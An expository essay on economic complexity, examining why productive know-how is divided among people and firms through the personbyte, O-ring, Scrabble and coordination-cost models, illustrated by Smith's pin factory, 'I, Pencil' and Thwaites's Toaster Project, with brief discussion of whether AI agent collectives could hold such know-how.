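# Economic Complexity and the Productive Know-How Spread Across Networks of Firms

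## What productive know-how is and why it is divided

Productive know-how is the practical ability to make something or provide a service, whether or not anyone has written it down. Filling a cavity, welding and managing a port all require it. Most modern goods need more know-how than one person can acquire. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), a study of what countries make and export, gives the computer as an example. Nobody knows how to make one from scratch, because that requires knowledge of battery technology, liquid crystals, microprocessor design, metallurgy, software development and many other fields. Societies overcome this limit by dividing the know-how among millions of specialists, whom firms and markets connect.

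AI systems can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and developers run them in large groups. Whether such a group could hold the know-how spread across millions of human specialists depends on why people divided it and on what it means for a group to hold know-how.

### The basic terms

Writers on economic complexity define know-how differently. White and Cheston (2024), in *Digging into Data*, a presentation from the Growth Lab at Harvard, define it broadly as the ability to perform a task, and define collective know-how as the competence to do things that only teams can do. Balland, Broekel and colleagues (2021), in *The new paradigm of economic complexity*, use a stricter definition. They divide productive knowledge into tools, which people can ship, codes such as manuals and formulas, which people can send, and know-how, which "resides in brains and only in brains". Driving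 to work, for example, requires a tool (the car), codes (the rules of the road) and know-how (the skill of driving). Read literally, the strict definition means that no machine could have know-how, whatever the evidence about AI. Balland and colleagues concede in a footnote that the boundary moves, and that AI is putting into tools and codes some know-how that people had thought uniquely human. A good reason to prefer the broad definition is that it leaves open whether machines can have know-how.

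A capability is a non-interchangeable ingredient of production, such as a skill, a technique, an institution or a piece of infrastructure. Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, observe that a country's oil pipelines are no use for moving fresh fruit, whereas a cold store used for one kind of produce can serve others. Likewise, making cotton shirts takes different skills from making chocolate, and it makes little sense to ask which takes more. Gomez-Lievano (2018), in *Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity*, makes the strict assumption that no capability can replace another and that a producer who lacks one ingredient makes nothing, just as a restaurant with three chefs but no food licence cannot open. In practice, producers sometimes work around a missing capability, and in some models the lack of one only lowers the chance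 that production succeeds.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to catch a ball or tie a knot. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. According to *Tacit Knowledge*, a London School of Economics guide to his ideas, Polanyi thought an apprentice acquires such knowledge by watching and copying a master, picking up rules that the master does not know he follows. This process is slow and works person to person. Hausmann and colleagues build much of their theory on tacit knowledge. They argue that if people could learn everything by reading, poor countries would catch up with rich ones very quickly.

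Whether a machine could acquire tacit knowledge depends on what Polanyi meant, which is ambiguous according to the LSE guide. He may have meant that people follow rules they don't need to state or, more strongly, that nobody could state those rules even in principle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the whole category, arguing that if someone knows how to do something, there must be an answer to the question of how it is done. A machine that reproduced the performance would contain such an answer in its program. The guide's reply is that the same result can have different causes, since a mechanical watch and a quartz watch keep the same time by different means. That is a fair reply about minds, but it matters less for production, where a buyer wants a watch that keeps time. A machine that did the job would show that the job does not require tacit knowledge, even if people continued to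 do it tacitly.

In the description of *The 3 Laws of Knowledge* (2025), a podcast from Machine Learning Street Talk, Hidalgo rejects the idea that writing knowledge down, or training an AI on it, amounts to copying it. His point is compatible with Fodor's. A machine might be able to acquire a skill, but not from text, just as a person does not learn the guitar from a book about guitars. It might need practice and feedback from the thing it is trying to make.

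A firm is a team under common management that combines different people's skills to sell something. In a shirt company, some people design, others buy cloth, cut, sew, pack or advertise, and somebody has to finance the business and get the others to cooperate. A production network is a set of firms that supply one another. The shirt company buys its fabric, so it benefits from know-how about looms without employing a weaver. It also relies on other organisations for electricity, clean water and transport, none of which the plant manager has to understand.

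An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. An agent that keeps an office supplied with printer paper would check the stock, compare prices, place an order and contact the supplier if nothing came. Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines agents by planning, reasoning and tool use. An AI collective is a group of many such agents, copies of one model or of several, that work together and exchange information. For a wedding, one agent might collect caterers' quotes while another tracks the budget and a third updates the seating plan as guests reply. Inria (2026), the French institute for computing research, found that definitions of "agentic AI" share two features: some autonomy in pursuing a goal and orchestrated collaboration among several agents.

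### Two gains from dividing work

The classic account of why people divide work is Adam Smith's description of a small pin factory he had seen, in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Making a pin took about eighteen operations. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, others cut, pointed and ground it, and the head took two or three more steps. Ten men shared these operations and made about twelve pounds of pins a day. At roughly 4,000 pins to the pound, that is 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith reckoned that a man working alone and without training could certainly not make twenty pins in a day, and perhaps not even one. The factory therefore raised output per man at least 240 times, and perhaps 4,800 times.

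Smith gave three reasons why dividing work makes it go faster: people become more dexterous at a task they repeat, they lose no time switching between kinds of work, and those who give their whole attention to one operation tend to invent machines for it. His comparison of the pin factory with a lone man overstates the benefit of dividing the work a little, because the lone man lacks training as well as help. Smith's figures for nails allow a rough correction, since a nail-maker does every step himself, from blowing the bellows to forging the head. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, while boys who had never done any other work could each make more than 2,300. Practice at making the whole product therefore raised output by a factor of about eight to eleven, and the rest of the pin factory's advantage must come from something else.

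One patient person could learn all eighteen operations of pin-making, so the ten pin-makers gained little besides speed by dividing them. Later in the same chapter, Smith describes a day-labourer's coarse woollen coat, which needed a shepherd, a wool-sorter, a comber, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver, a fuller and a dresser. Merchants and sailors brought the dyer's materials from distant countries, and the shepherd's shears alone required a miner, a furnace-builder, a charcoal-burner, a brick-maker, a millwright and a smith. Smith put the number of people who provide for even the poorest person in a civilised country at many thousands. Nobody could learn all those trades, however long they practised, so dividing the work also lets the group make things that no single member knows how to make.

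Hausmann and colleagues make this second gain the centre of what they call a modern reinterpretation of Smith. Friedrich Hayek (1937) had already written, in *Economics and Knowledge*, of a "Division of Knowledge" at least as important as the division of labour, and complained that economists had completely neglected it. The gain depends on people knowing different things. Hausmann and colleagues note that each member of a hunter-gatherer society has to know a great deal to survive, but all of them know much the same things, so together they know little more than any one member. In a modern economy, each person knows only a small part of an enormous total.

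Gomez-Lievano traces the need to divide know-how to human limits on how well people reason, how much they can learn and how much they can pass on. Limited learning makes people specialise, and because specialists cannot pass on everything they know through a shared manual, they have to form teams. Hidalgo calls the maximum amount of productive know-how one person can hold a personbyte. American universities have adapted to limited learning by adding subjects instead of lengthening the undergraduate degree, which has taken four years for about four centuries while knowledge has grown vastly. The 2010 federal list of occupations had 840 entries, 78 of them in healthcare, but even these categories are broad. Hidalgo (2025), in *The Infinite Alphabet*, points out that a chemist in a candy factory does different work from a chemist at a copper mine. A thousand industries and a thousand occupations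 would make a million such combinations, with about a thousand people in each if a billion workers were spread across them. The million is an illustration rather than a count, because some combinations do not exist.

These limits apply to people. One AI model can answer questions in far more fields than any person can, so an AI collective may need to divide work less than a human economy does, or may divide it quite differently. But adding copies of the same model brings only the pin-maker's gain. A thousand copies get more work done than one, though they start out knowing only what that one knows. As with the hunter-gatherers, total knowledge grows only if the members come to know different things.

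### Three senses of holding know-how

A group can store, combine and renew know-how, and it may do one of these well and another badly. It stores know-how when every piece a job needs exists somewhere among its members, files and machines. It combines know-how when it brings the right pieces together for a particular job at the right time. It renews know-how by practising it, teaching it to newcomers and revising it as materials, rules and customers change.

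Specialisation lets a society store more knowledge, Hausmann and colleagues write, but the pieces still have to be joined to be of use. If a product needs the knowledge of a hundred different people, either one organisation or a network of organisations must bring them together. Hayek asked how a network could do this, when each person has only fragments of knowledge and a planner could produce the same result only by knowing everything that all of them know. He did not claim a full answer, and he accused his fellow economists of dodging the question by assuming that everyone knows everything. He suggested that in most cases it is enough if, in each field, some margin of people have the relevant knowledge among them. If that is right, an AI collective would not need one agent that knows the whole plan. It would still face the lost time, errors and conflicts of interest that arise when divided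 work has to be joined up.

Yachay, a planned "city of knowledge" in Ecuador, shows that a place can gather experts without combining their know-how. The government budgeted about $1 billion for a technical university and a surrounding city on former sugarcane land some 120 km north of Quito, and Yachay opened in 2014. According to Hidalgo, it recruited well-qualified people, among them a physicist from the University of Vienna and a geologist from East Carolina University. But the university's president disparaged the faculty's research, and the faculty accused him of turning a research university into an ordinary teaching college. In 2017 the university dismissed six scientists, including both of those recruits and the chancellor. These quarrels were not Yachay's only problem, since it also lacked things that no scientist could have supplied, even piped water.

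In Thought Economics' interview *César Hidalgo on The Laws of Knowledge*, Hidalgo compares it with the founding of Donetsk, which also began on almost empty land. The industrialist John Hughes filled seven ships with equipment and about a hundred people, and had them make one simple product, pig iron. Hidalgo thinks it mattered that they came as a group, because some of what a team knows lies in who works with whom.

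Renewal is the easiest of the three to overlook, because know-how in daily use seems permanent. Polanyi held that an art unused for a generation is lost, since there is no written prescription for it. Hidalgo's example of a defence against this loss is the Ise temple in Japan, which builders reconstruct every twenty years. The crews mix veterans of the last rebuilding with the people who will lead the next, so they preserve both the temple and the ability to build it. Hidalgo puts the natural rate of forgetting at 3% to 6% a month, which without practice would compound to a loss of 31% to 52% in a year. A trained AI model does not fade in this way, because its stored file does not change, but it can go out of date when the machines, suppliers and regulations covered by its training data change.

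### The study of economic complexity

The field that measures productive know-how is young. Hausmann, an economist, dates his interest to the 1990s, when he was chief economist of the Inter-American Development Bank. Moscatelli and Hamdan-Livramento (2025) report in *Rethinking Innovation* that he saw countries stabilise their finances and open their markets without achieving the expected growth, and concluded that know-how was missing. In 2007, Hidalgo, Klinger, the physicist Albert-László Barabási and Hausmann published a map of which products the same countries tend to export. In *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) compared a country to a bucket of Lego and its products to the models a child could build from it, then tried to infer the pieces from the models. That work led to the Economic Complexity Index, a score for how much know-how a country's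 exports reveal.

Exports are still the main source of data, but they leave out much, including most services. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, list other records that researchers have since used in the same way: patents, scientific papers, regional employment, workers' moves between industries and open-source software. Other economists study what happens to output when an experienced worker leaves or a supplier fails, which tests more directly whether the know-how was hard to replace. The evidence for AI collectives is newer and more mixed, consisting of economic models, laboratory experiments on groups of agents, records of agents already working in businesses, and forecasts.

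## Models of how much one person or firm can know

### Limits on people and firms

The theory of divided know-how starts from the limits on how well people reason, how much they can learn and how much they can pass on. Gomez-Lievano argues that if skills are hard to pass from one person to another, a firm or city will usually acquire a new skill by attracting someone who already has it. On his account, people come together mainly to combine what they know, and learning from one another plays a smaller part in economic development.

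Hidalgo's personbyte is a unit equal to the most that one person can learn. A guitar-maker has to know which wood vibrates well, how to cut and shape it, where the frets go and how tight to string it, and one craftsman can learn all that. According to Hidalgo in *Understanding Economic Complexity*, putting a man on the Moon probably takes hundreds of thousands of personbytes.

Nobody has measured a personbyte, and no test shows when a person can learn no more. The Moon figure is therefore a rough count of people, which is a poor measure of know-how. Smith's ten pin-makers would count as ten personbytes, although any one of them could have learned the whole trade.

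The firmbyte is Hidalgo's name for the most know-how one firm can hold before the work must be split among several firms. The CFA Institute's review of his 2015 book *Why Information Grows* describes it as the point at which a firm does better to work with another firm than to develop everything itself, and uses River Rouge, the huge plant that Ford completed in the 1920s, as its example. Like the personbyte, the firmbyte has no measured size. But while a personbyte is a capacity, the firmbyte as the review describes it depends on how good other firms are, so it could change without anyone in the firm learning or forgetting anything.

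In *César A. Hidalgo*, Shah quotes Hidalgo as saying that the knowledge of individuals, teams and firms grows and then levels off at a "carrying capacity". He thinks society's knowledge looks unlimited because new teams keep overtaking old ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain what sets the limit for a team or firm. The rest of this section covers models that explain the limit in different ways, only some of which involve the capacity of a person's brain.

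### When every step has to work

*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, describes how Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, tried in 1957 to explain why a few researchers in any laboratory publish far more than their colleagues. To publish a paper, a researcher has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the revisions. If each of these eight steps has its own chance of success, the rate of publishing is proportional to the product of those chances. A researcher who is 50% better than average at every step will then publish about 26 times as much as the average (1.5^8 ≈ 26), while one who is hopeless at any single step will publish almost nothing.

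The skewed output that Shockley found does not prove him right. Readers of the post pointed out that early success brings money and attention, which bring more success, and that this would produce much the same pattern. They also noticed that collaborators can cover for one another. A bad writer with good ideas can find a co-author who writes well, so a team only needs somebody adequate for each hurdle.

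*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies the same multiplication to whole economies. The title refers to the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) calls Kremer's model the Kremer-Shockley model and derives the Economic Complexity Index from a more general version. In its simplest form, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, output is proportional to p^n. Over 100 steps, workers who succeed 99% of the time at each step produce about 0.37 of the maximum output, roughly sixty times the 0.006 produced by workers who succeed 95% of the time.

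Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Good workers are therefore worth most alongside other good workers. Suppose a product has two steps, and four workers have success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Pairing workers of equal skill gives an expected output of 0.81 plus 0.25, or 1.06 units. Mixed pairs give 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. Kremer also calculates that if everyone's reliability at both machine maintenance and accounting fell by half, output would fall by 75%, and so would the reward for becoming more skilled at any other task.

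In p^n, n counts the ways a product can go wrong, so it is higher for a car than for a bicycle, however many people build them. Dividing the same work into more tasks does not in itself make failure more likely. As Kremer says, there is no reason to expect more errors when one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut. A waiter's job can be counted as one task with a success rate of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with success rates of about 0.99 each, which multiply to about 0.97.

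The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody repairs them. Kremer considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end of such a process, because a mistake there ruins more valuable material.

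Being able to redo a failed step raises the chance of success much more. If someone catches every failure and the workers with a success rate of 0.95 can retry each step once, each step succeeds with probability 0.9975, and the chance of completing all 100 rises from 0.006 to 0.78. But this works only if the checker can recognise a bad result and the second attempt does not repeat the error of the first.

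### Capabilities as letters

Products in Kremer's model differ in how many steps they need, but the steps are otherwise alike. Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011), in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*, let products require different kinds of capabilities. Economists call this the "Scrabble" model because capabilities are like letters and products are like words. A place can make any product for which it has all the required capabilities. A shoe factory and a circuit-board factory both need accountants and cleaners, but only the shoe factory needs leather tanners.

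The letters represent capabilities, which need not be skills. Hausmann and Hidalgo leave out whatever a producer can easily import, since that does not determine where production happens. Because some inputs can replace others, they group substitutes into single capabilities until no remaining capability can replace another.

Kremer's model predicts that rich countries will leave simple goods to poor ones, because skilled workers are too expensive to use on them. The Scrabble model predicts that rich countries will make simple goods too, because a country that can make complex goods can also make simple ones. Trade data favour the Scrabble model here. In 2000 the Netherlands exported something in 745 of 772 product categories and Cameroon in only 91, although their populations were about the same size. However, Hausmann and Hidalgo partly assume this result, because countries in their model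 make everything they can, whatever the price. They admit that they have not explained why rich countries' simple goods survive competition from places with lower costs.

If a place has a given share of all capabilities, and a product needs x capabilities drawn at random, the chance that the place can make the product is that share raised to the power x. A place with half of all capabilities can make a ten-capability product with a chance of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. If its share rises to 0.6, the chance rises to about 0.006, roughly six times as high. For a product that needs only two capabilities, the same increase raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.36, a factor of about 1.4. Gaining capabilities therefore raises the chance by a larger factor for products that need more of them.

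A new capability also helps most in places that already have many. Hausmann and Hidalgo imagine a world with 50 capabilities in which the average product needs 30. If such a world has 5,000 products, their formula implies that a country with 40 capabilities could make about eight of them, and a forty-first capability would raise the number to about 16. A country with five capabilities could make none, even after adding a sixth. Hausmann and Hidalgo call this the quiescence trap. Few people will train as circuit engravers in a country with no reliable electricity, and an electricity company there would have no circuit-board makers as customers.

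A government can try to break the trap by supplying a missing capability itself, but this is least likely to work where the trap is deepest, because many other capabilities are missing too. Trade offers a better way out. A country that wanted to make shirts once had to master design, buying cloth, cutting, sewing, branding and distribution. Now it can start by cutting and sewing to a foreign company's order, which in the model amounts to spelling a shorter word, and add the other capabilities gradually.

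Hausmann and Hidalgo got the best match to export data with 65 to 80 capabilities, of which the average country had a little under nine in ten. That is far more ingredients than the labour and capital of most growth models, but far fewer than the number of human skills, as one would expect after grouping skills into capabilities. Nobody has identified what the 65 to 80 are. The basic version of the model gives every country the same chance of having each capability, so it predicts a narrower spread in the number of products countries export than the data show. Giving each country its own chance fixes this but adds one parameter per country. *The Dynamics of Nestedness Predicts the Evolution of Industrial Ecosystems* (2012) found a related failure. Countries with few exports tend to make a subset of what more diversified countries make, and the basic version did not reproduce the strength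 of this pattern, though a variant called the uniform model did. These tests cast more doubt on the specific numbers than on the central idea that products need many capabilities at once.

Gomez-Lievano applies the same reasoning to one person in a city. Suppose making shoes takes ten capabilities and an entrepreneur can act as designer and manager, so that her chance of having any given capability is 0.2. Her chance of having all ten herself is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If she lives in a city that has a 0.8 chance of supplying each capability, through colleagues, friends, firms or public services, she goes without a capability only when both she and the city lack it. Her chance of getting all ten is then 0.84^10, or about 17%.

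From there, one more capability's worth of learning by the entrepreneur would raise her chance to 22%, whereas one more in the city would raise it to 43%. Her own learning is often redundant because the city could probably have supplied that capability anyway, while a capability the city gains is almost certainly one she lacked. Gomez-Lievano concedes that the comparison ignores the cost of each improvement. Training one person is surely cheaper than improving a city, but improving the city also helps every other entrepreneur in it.

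### The cost of joining up the work

Nothing so far explains why teams stop growing. If dividing work always helped, every worker in the market would belong to one enormous team and do one tiny task. Smith thought the size of the market set the limit, but Becker and Murphy (1994) disagree in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a reprint of their 1992 article. Several factories made pins in Smith's England, even though pins were cheap to ship and one larger factory could have specialised further. Becker and Murphy argue that the factories didn't merge because coordinating the larger team would have cost more than the extra specialisation gained.

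Their model starts with identical workers. A product needs a continuous range of tasks, which a team of n people divides equally. In a larger team, each person has a smaller range of tasks and more time to get good at it, so output per person rises with n. But coordination cost also rises with n. The team is at its best size when an extra member would add as much to coordination cost per person as to output per person.

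Suppose each member of a team of n people produces 10 times the square root of n units, and coordination uses up half a unit of each member's output for every person in the team. Net output per member is then highest in a team of 100, at 50 units. The best size rises to 400 if coordination uses up half as much, or if it uses up the same amount but better general knowledge doubles what specialists can produce.

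Becker and Murphy list three main sources of coordination cost. Members of a large team have more reason to shirk, since each gets a smaller share of what the team earns. An indispensable specialist may hold up the others for more money. And when more people pass on information, some of it is more likely to be wrong or misleading. Paediatricians in a city would learn more about measles if they treated nothing else, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Specialising makes more sense for liver disease or cancer, which take much more knowledge to treat.

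The model predicts that specialisation will increase as knowledge grows. Becker and Murphy report that probably no more than 15% of physicians in the United States were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% by the time they wrote. This increase supports the model, but American physicians were also much more specialised than those in Canada and western Europe, which had about as much medical knowledge. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that many of their examples would also fit Smith's explanation.

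A "team" in their sense can extend over many firms. The companies that supply General Motors with car doors belong to the team that makes the car, and whether General Motors makes its own doors depends on which arrangement is cheaper to coordinate. This dependence on coordination costs is the best reason to doubt that a firmbyte is a fixed amount. Kremer reports that McDonald's in Russia could neither buy good enough beef nor import it, so it arranged to produce its own. McDonald's took on the work because it had no reliable supplier, not because it had become better at holding know-how.

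Coordination also takes less effort if people don't need to consult an expert about everything. Finding the person who can solve a particular problem is hard, especially when the worker who has the problem doesn't know what kind it is. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) shows that a hierarchy is a natural response. Production workers learn to deal with the easiest or most common problems and pass the rest up to specialised problem solvers. If the workers on a factory floor meet 1,000 problems a day and can handle 900 of them, the engineers above see only 100. The workers don't have to learn things they would rarely use, and the engineers spend no time on routine faults.

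Law firms provide some evidence. *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, by Garicano and Hubbard, uses data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that this arrangement raises production by at least 30%. The estimate comes from fitting a model of such hierarchies to the data, so it depends on the model being roughly right. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, describes the wider empirical literature as young but favourable so far. Garicano is an author of the theory, the estimate and the survey, so more tests by other people would be welcome.

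### Which limits come from the brain

The personbyte is the clearest example of a limit specific to human beings. Its size depends on how fast people learn, how much they forget and how many working years they have. Any physical learner has some limit, but there is no reason for another kind of learner to have the same one. Becker and Murphy appeal to "limited human capacities" only once, to explain why adding to a person's knowledge eventually brings smaller returns. The rest of their argument would hold for workers with unlimited memories, as long as getting good at a task took time.

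Severe difficulty in passing on knowledge is also a human limitation. A master needs years to train an apprentice, while someone with access to a trained AI model's file can copy everything in it. Copying would weaken the reason for specialisation in Becker and Murphy's model, where each worker has to invest separately in a skill. If others could copy what one member of a group had learned about a task, only that member would have to spend time learning it. However, the calculation in which a second attempt raised the chance of success from 0.006 to 0.78 assumed that the second attempt was independent of the first. An exact copy may fail at the same step for the same reason, and may also miss the error when it checks the work.

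Limits on reasoning are harder to classify because they come partly from people and partly from the problem. People can compare only a handful of possibilities, but 70 capabilities can be combined in 2^70 ways, more than a billion trillion, and often the only way to be sure that a new combination works is to try to make something with it. A better reasoner would choose better trials but would still have to wait for the results.

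The limits in the weak-link and Scrabble models do not depend on human brains. If any group must complete 100 unchecked steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^100. The group can improve those odds only by raising p, removing steps or catching mistakes. The Scrabble model is more demanding than the personbyte because its letters include capabilities that are not skills, such as a port, which a single mind with every skill in the world would still lack.

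Some coordination costs, such as shirking and hold-up, arise because people have separate interests. Becker and Murphy note that families could divide work extensively because altruism reduced both problems. A group whose members all wanted the same thing would avoid much of that cost, but it would still have to get information to the right member in time. Honeybees are useful evidence because they don't have human brains and presumably aren't motivated by pay. Becker and Murphy cite research showing that bees divide work by age less fully in small colonies than in large ones, and that the division also depends on how hard it is to communicate where the food is.

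Hierarchy arises in Garicano's model because learning and finding the right expert both take time or other resources, which is not unique to people. If learning took none, every worker would know everything and never need to pass a problem up. If finding the right expert took none, a worker could go straight to that expert without passing through any levels. A group that needs fewer resources than people do to learn and communicate might therefore need fewer levels or different ones. It could do without levels altogether only if learning or finding the right expert took almost no resources.

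## Attempts to make a toaster and other goods alone

### The pencil nobody knows how to make

If the models are right, one person working alone should be unable to make most modern products. The best-known statement of this idea is older than the models and comes from the American free-market movement. In *I, Pencil*, Read (1958) wrote in the voice of a wooden pencil and claimed that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knew how to make a pencil, although American factories made about one and a half billion a year.

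Read supports the claim by listing a pencil's inputs. Loggers in California and Oregon cut the cedar, and a mill slices it into slats, then tints, waxes and dries them. The lead is graphite from Ceylon mixed with Mississippi clay, baked at 1,850°F (about 1,010°C) and treated with Mexican wax. The lacquer requires castor oil, the metal band requires copper and zinc, and the eraser requires rape-seed oil, sulphur chloride and Italian pumice. Read also counts the people who made the saws, poured concrete for the dam that powers the mill, kept the lighthouses that guided the graphite ships and picked the loggers' coffee. By this count, millions of people help to make a pencil, and even the president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny part of the know-how.

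Whether one person can know how to make a pencil depends on the materials and tools they start with. In *Getting the Lead In*, Gray (2004) describes making six pencils at home from a block of graphite of a kind sold on eBay and some cedar boards meant for lining closets. He sawed the graphite into strips, glued them into slots in the cedar, covered them with more cedar and cut the pencils apart. They wrote well. So one person can know how to make a pencil from graphite and cedar. But nobody knows how to make the pencil and also the saw, the glue, the electricity and everything needed to produce them. That is nearly as true of a wooden spoon carved with a steel knife.

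Read observed that nobody directs all the people who contribute to a pencil, and that most of them are working for things they want more than pencils. He concluded that governments should leave "all creative energies uninhibited". His reasoning resembles Hayek's argument about prices and local knowledge, and he was right that no planner oversees the whole chain. But his comparison with the post weakens his conclusion. He wrote that no individual knows how to deliver a nation's mail, yet a government organisation was delivering it at the time. The pencil example shows that markets can combine know-how that no individual has, but it doesn't show how well other arrangements could do so.

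### The Toaster Project

Fifty years later Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He took the idea from a Douglas Adams novel in which a stranded Earthman finds that he can make nothing more advanced than a sandwich on his own.

In *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2011) describes how he began in 2008 by taking apart the cheapest toaster he could find, which cost £3.94 (£3.99 according to Gizmodo). He counted 157 parts, or 404 when he separated them into their smallest pieces. He could distinguish 38 materials by eye and thought a chemist would find more than 100.

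Thwaites described the rules he had set himself in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a goat to avoid existential dread* (2024). He had to make a real toaster from raw materials, using only tools and processes with some pre-industrial equivalent. He also wanted it to pop up. Jan Cilliers, a professor of mineral processing at Imperial College London, told him that an older design would be much simpler, but Thwaites kept to his plan.

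Thwaites reduced the materials to five: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. Most toasters have a heating element made of nickel and chromium, but extracting chromium produces a toxic by-product, so he chose Constantan, an alloy of roughly 55% copper and 45% nickel. He also replaced the brass in the plug with copper.

He started with iron. Keil's *Everyday Technology Is Becoming a Black Box. Is There a Cost?* reports that a veteran miner gave him 40 kg of high-grade ore, which he took home in a suitcase. Modern metallurgy textbooks were no help, because they don't explain how to smelt ore without a smelting plant. Instead he followed a woodcut from a sixteenth-century treatise, using a chimney pot as the furnace and a leaf blower as the bellows. He fed it ore and charcoal for 15 hours and got a heavy, magnetic lump. He boasted that he had made iron, but the lump shattered when he heated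 it and hit it with a hammer.

By then he had used up his ore and partly melted his furnace. He found a 2001 patent for smelting iron ore with microwaves and tried it in his mother's microwave oven, packing insulation around a crucible of the partly smelted iron and running the oven at full power for about 30 minutes. Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience* reports that he went through three ovens. He explained in Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering* that each trial was short, so he could vary the times, crucibles and charcoal mixtures. Eventually he made workable lumps of iron about the size of a coin. He never made steel for a spring, so the toaster could not pop the toast up.

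Thwaites got his copper from an old mine on the Welsh island of Anglesey. The mine is a protected monument, so he could not dig there, but its acidic water contained dissolved copper. He extracted the copper with current from old phone chargers, cast the pins of the plug in cuttlefish shells and rolled the rest into wire. He peeled the mica off a quarry face in the Scottish Highlands. He had only two weeks left to get nickel and no mine he could get into, so he bought 11 Canadian commemorative coins on eBay and used them for the heating element, which broke Canadian law.

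He could not make the plastic case from raw materials. BP did not take up his request to collect a jug of crude oil from a North Sea rig. Making polypropylene also takes a pressure of about 200 pounds per square inch, and most pressure cookers reach 15. He tried potato starch, but the cases cracked and snails ate one of them. He finally melted waste plastic and pressed it into a mould he had carved from a tree trunk. He had hoped to insulate the wires with rubber from the trees at Kew Gardens, but the staff refused, so he left the wires bare.

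Thwaites's finished toaster had 23 parts and took nine months and 1,900 miles of travel to make. Not counting his labour, it cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the original. Make's *Text Tool*, a review of the book, says he first connected the toaster to a desktop power supply, which made the element hot but not hot enough to toast bread. Later, at a design conference in Rotterdam, he plugged it into the mains. In Science Friday's *Searching For Meaning In A Cheap Toaster*, a radio interview, he said it ran for about five seconds before the element melted. The bread came out warm. Thwaites thinks part of the element's wire was slightly too narrow, which raised the resistance there and made that part overheat.

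He relied on modern equipment or other people's work for every part of the toaster:

| Part of the project | Modern tools and bought or salvaged materials | Other people's help |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Shop toaster to copy, Wikipedia | Cilliers advised him on metals |
| Iron | Train, chimney pot, dustbin, leaf blower, temperature probe, microwave ovens | A miner gave him ore, and a patent described the microwave method |
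| Copper | Phone chargers, jeweller's wire-making machine | A retired geology professor took him into the mine |
| Mica | None reported | Earlier miners had opened the quarry |
| Nickel | Coins from eBay, jeweller's wire-making machine | The coins' makers had refined the metal |
| Plastic | Waste plastic | Chemists warned him off making it from oil, and a recycling firm advised him on melting |
| Electricity | Mains supply | Power companies generated it |

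Thwaites (2010) admits on his web page *The Toaster Project* that he "cheated quite a lot". He adds that even taking a train or walking to a mine in shoes he had not made was cheating. Under a strict version of his rules, he would have started naked in a forest and spent the nine months on food and shelter.

### A sandwich and a suit

Even Adams's sandwich is hard to make from scratch. *This man discovered the real cost of a single meal* (Addady, 2015) reports that Andy George, who makes videos in Minnesota, spent six months and $1,500 on one chicken sandwich. *Today* describes a 16-step process in which he planted a garden, harvested wheat and slaughtered a chicken. He also flew to the ocean to collect water for salt (Bangor Daily News, 2015). Weiss, in *It Took This Man 6 Months and $1,500*, quotes him as saying the sandwich tasted like "a corkboard dipped in lemon juice".

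George's sandwich is weak evidence about know-how. More skill would probably have improved the taste, but wheat and vegetables take months to grow however much the grower knows, and someone who lived by the sea would not have needed the flight.

Kelly Cobb, who taught at Drexel University in Philadelphia, set out to make a man's suit using only materials produced within 100 miles of her home. Twenty artisans worked on it for a total of 500 hours, and Cobb estimated that 8% of the materials still came from farther away. The Big Questions' *The $10,000 suit* (2009) values the labour at $20 an hour, or $10,000 in total. Unlike Thwaites, the artisans had relevant skills, and they finished the suit. The suit's cost therefore reflects the lack of factory machines and long production runs more than missing know-how.

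### What better information could have fixed

The same caution applies to the price of Thwaites's toaster. A factory can spread the cost of a mould or a furnace over a huge number of toasters, whereas all of Thwaites's costs went into one. Modern methods are also hard to use on a small scale. In the recorded talk *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites (2010) says that the smaller the scale he wanted to work on, the further back in time he had to go. Cilliers's research on the bubbles that separate metal particles from powdered ore helps mines that process vast quantities of rock, but it was no use to Thwaites, who had one suitcase of ore.

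The toaster project also did not measure a personbyte, the most that one person can learn, because Thwaites was a beginner at almost everything he tried and had nine months rather than a working life in which to learn.

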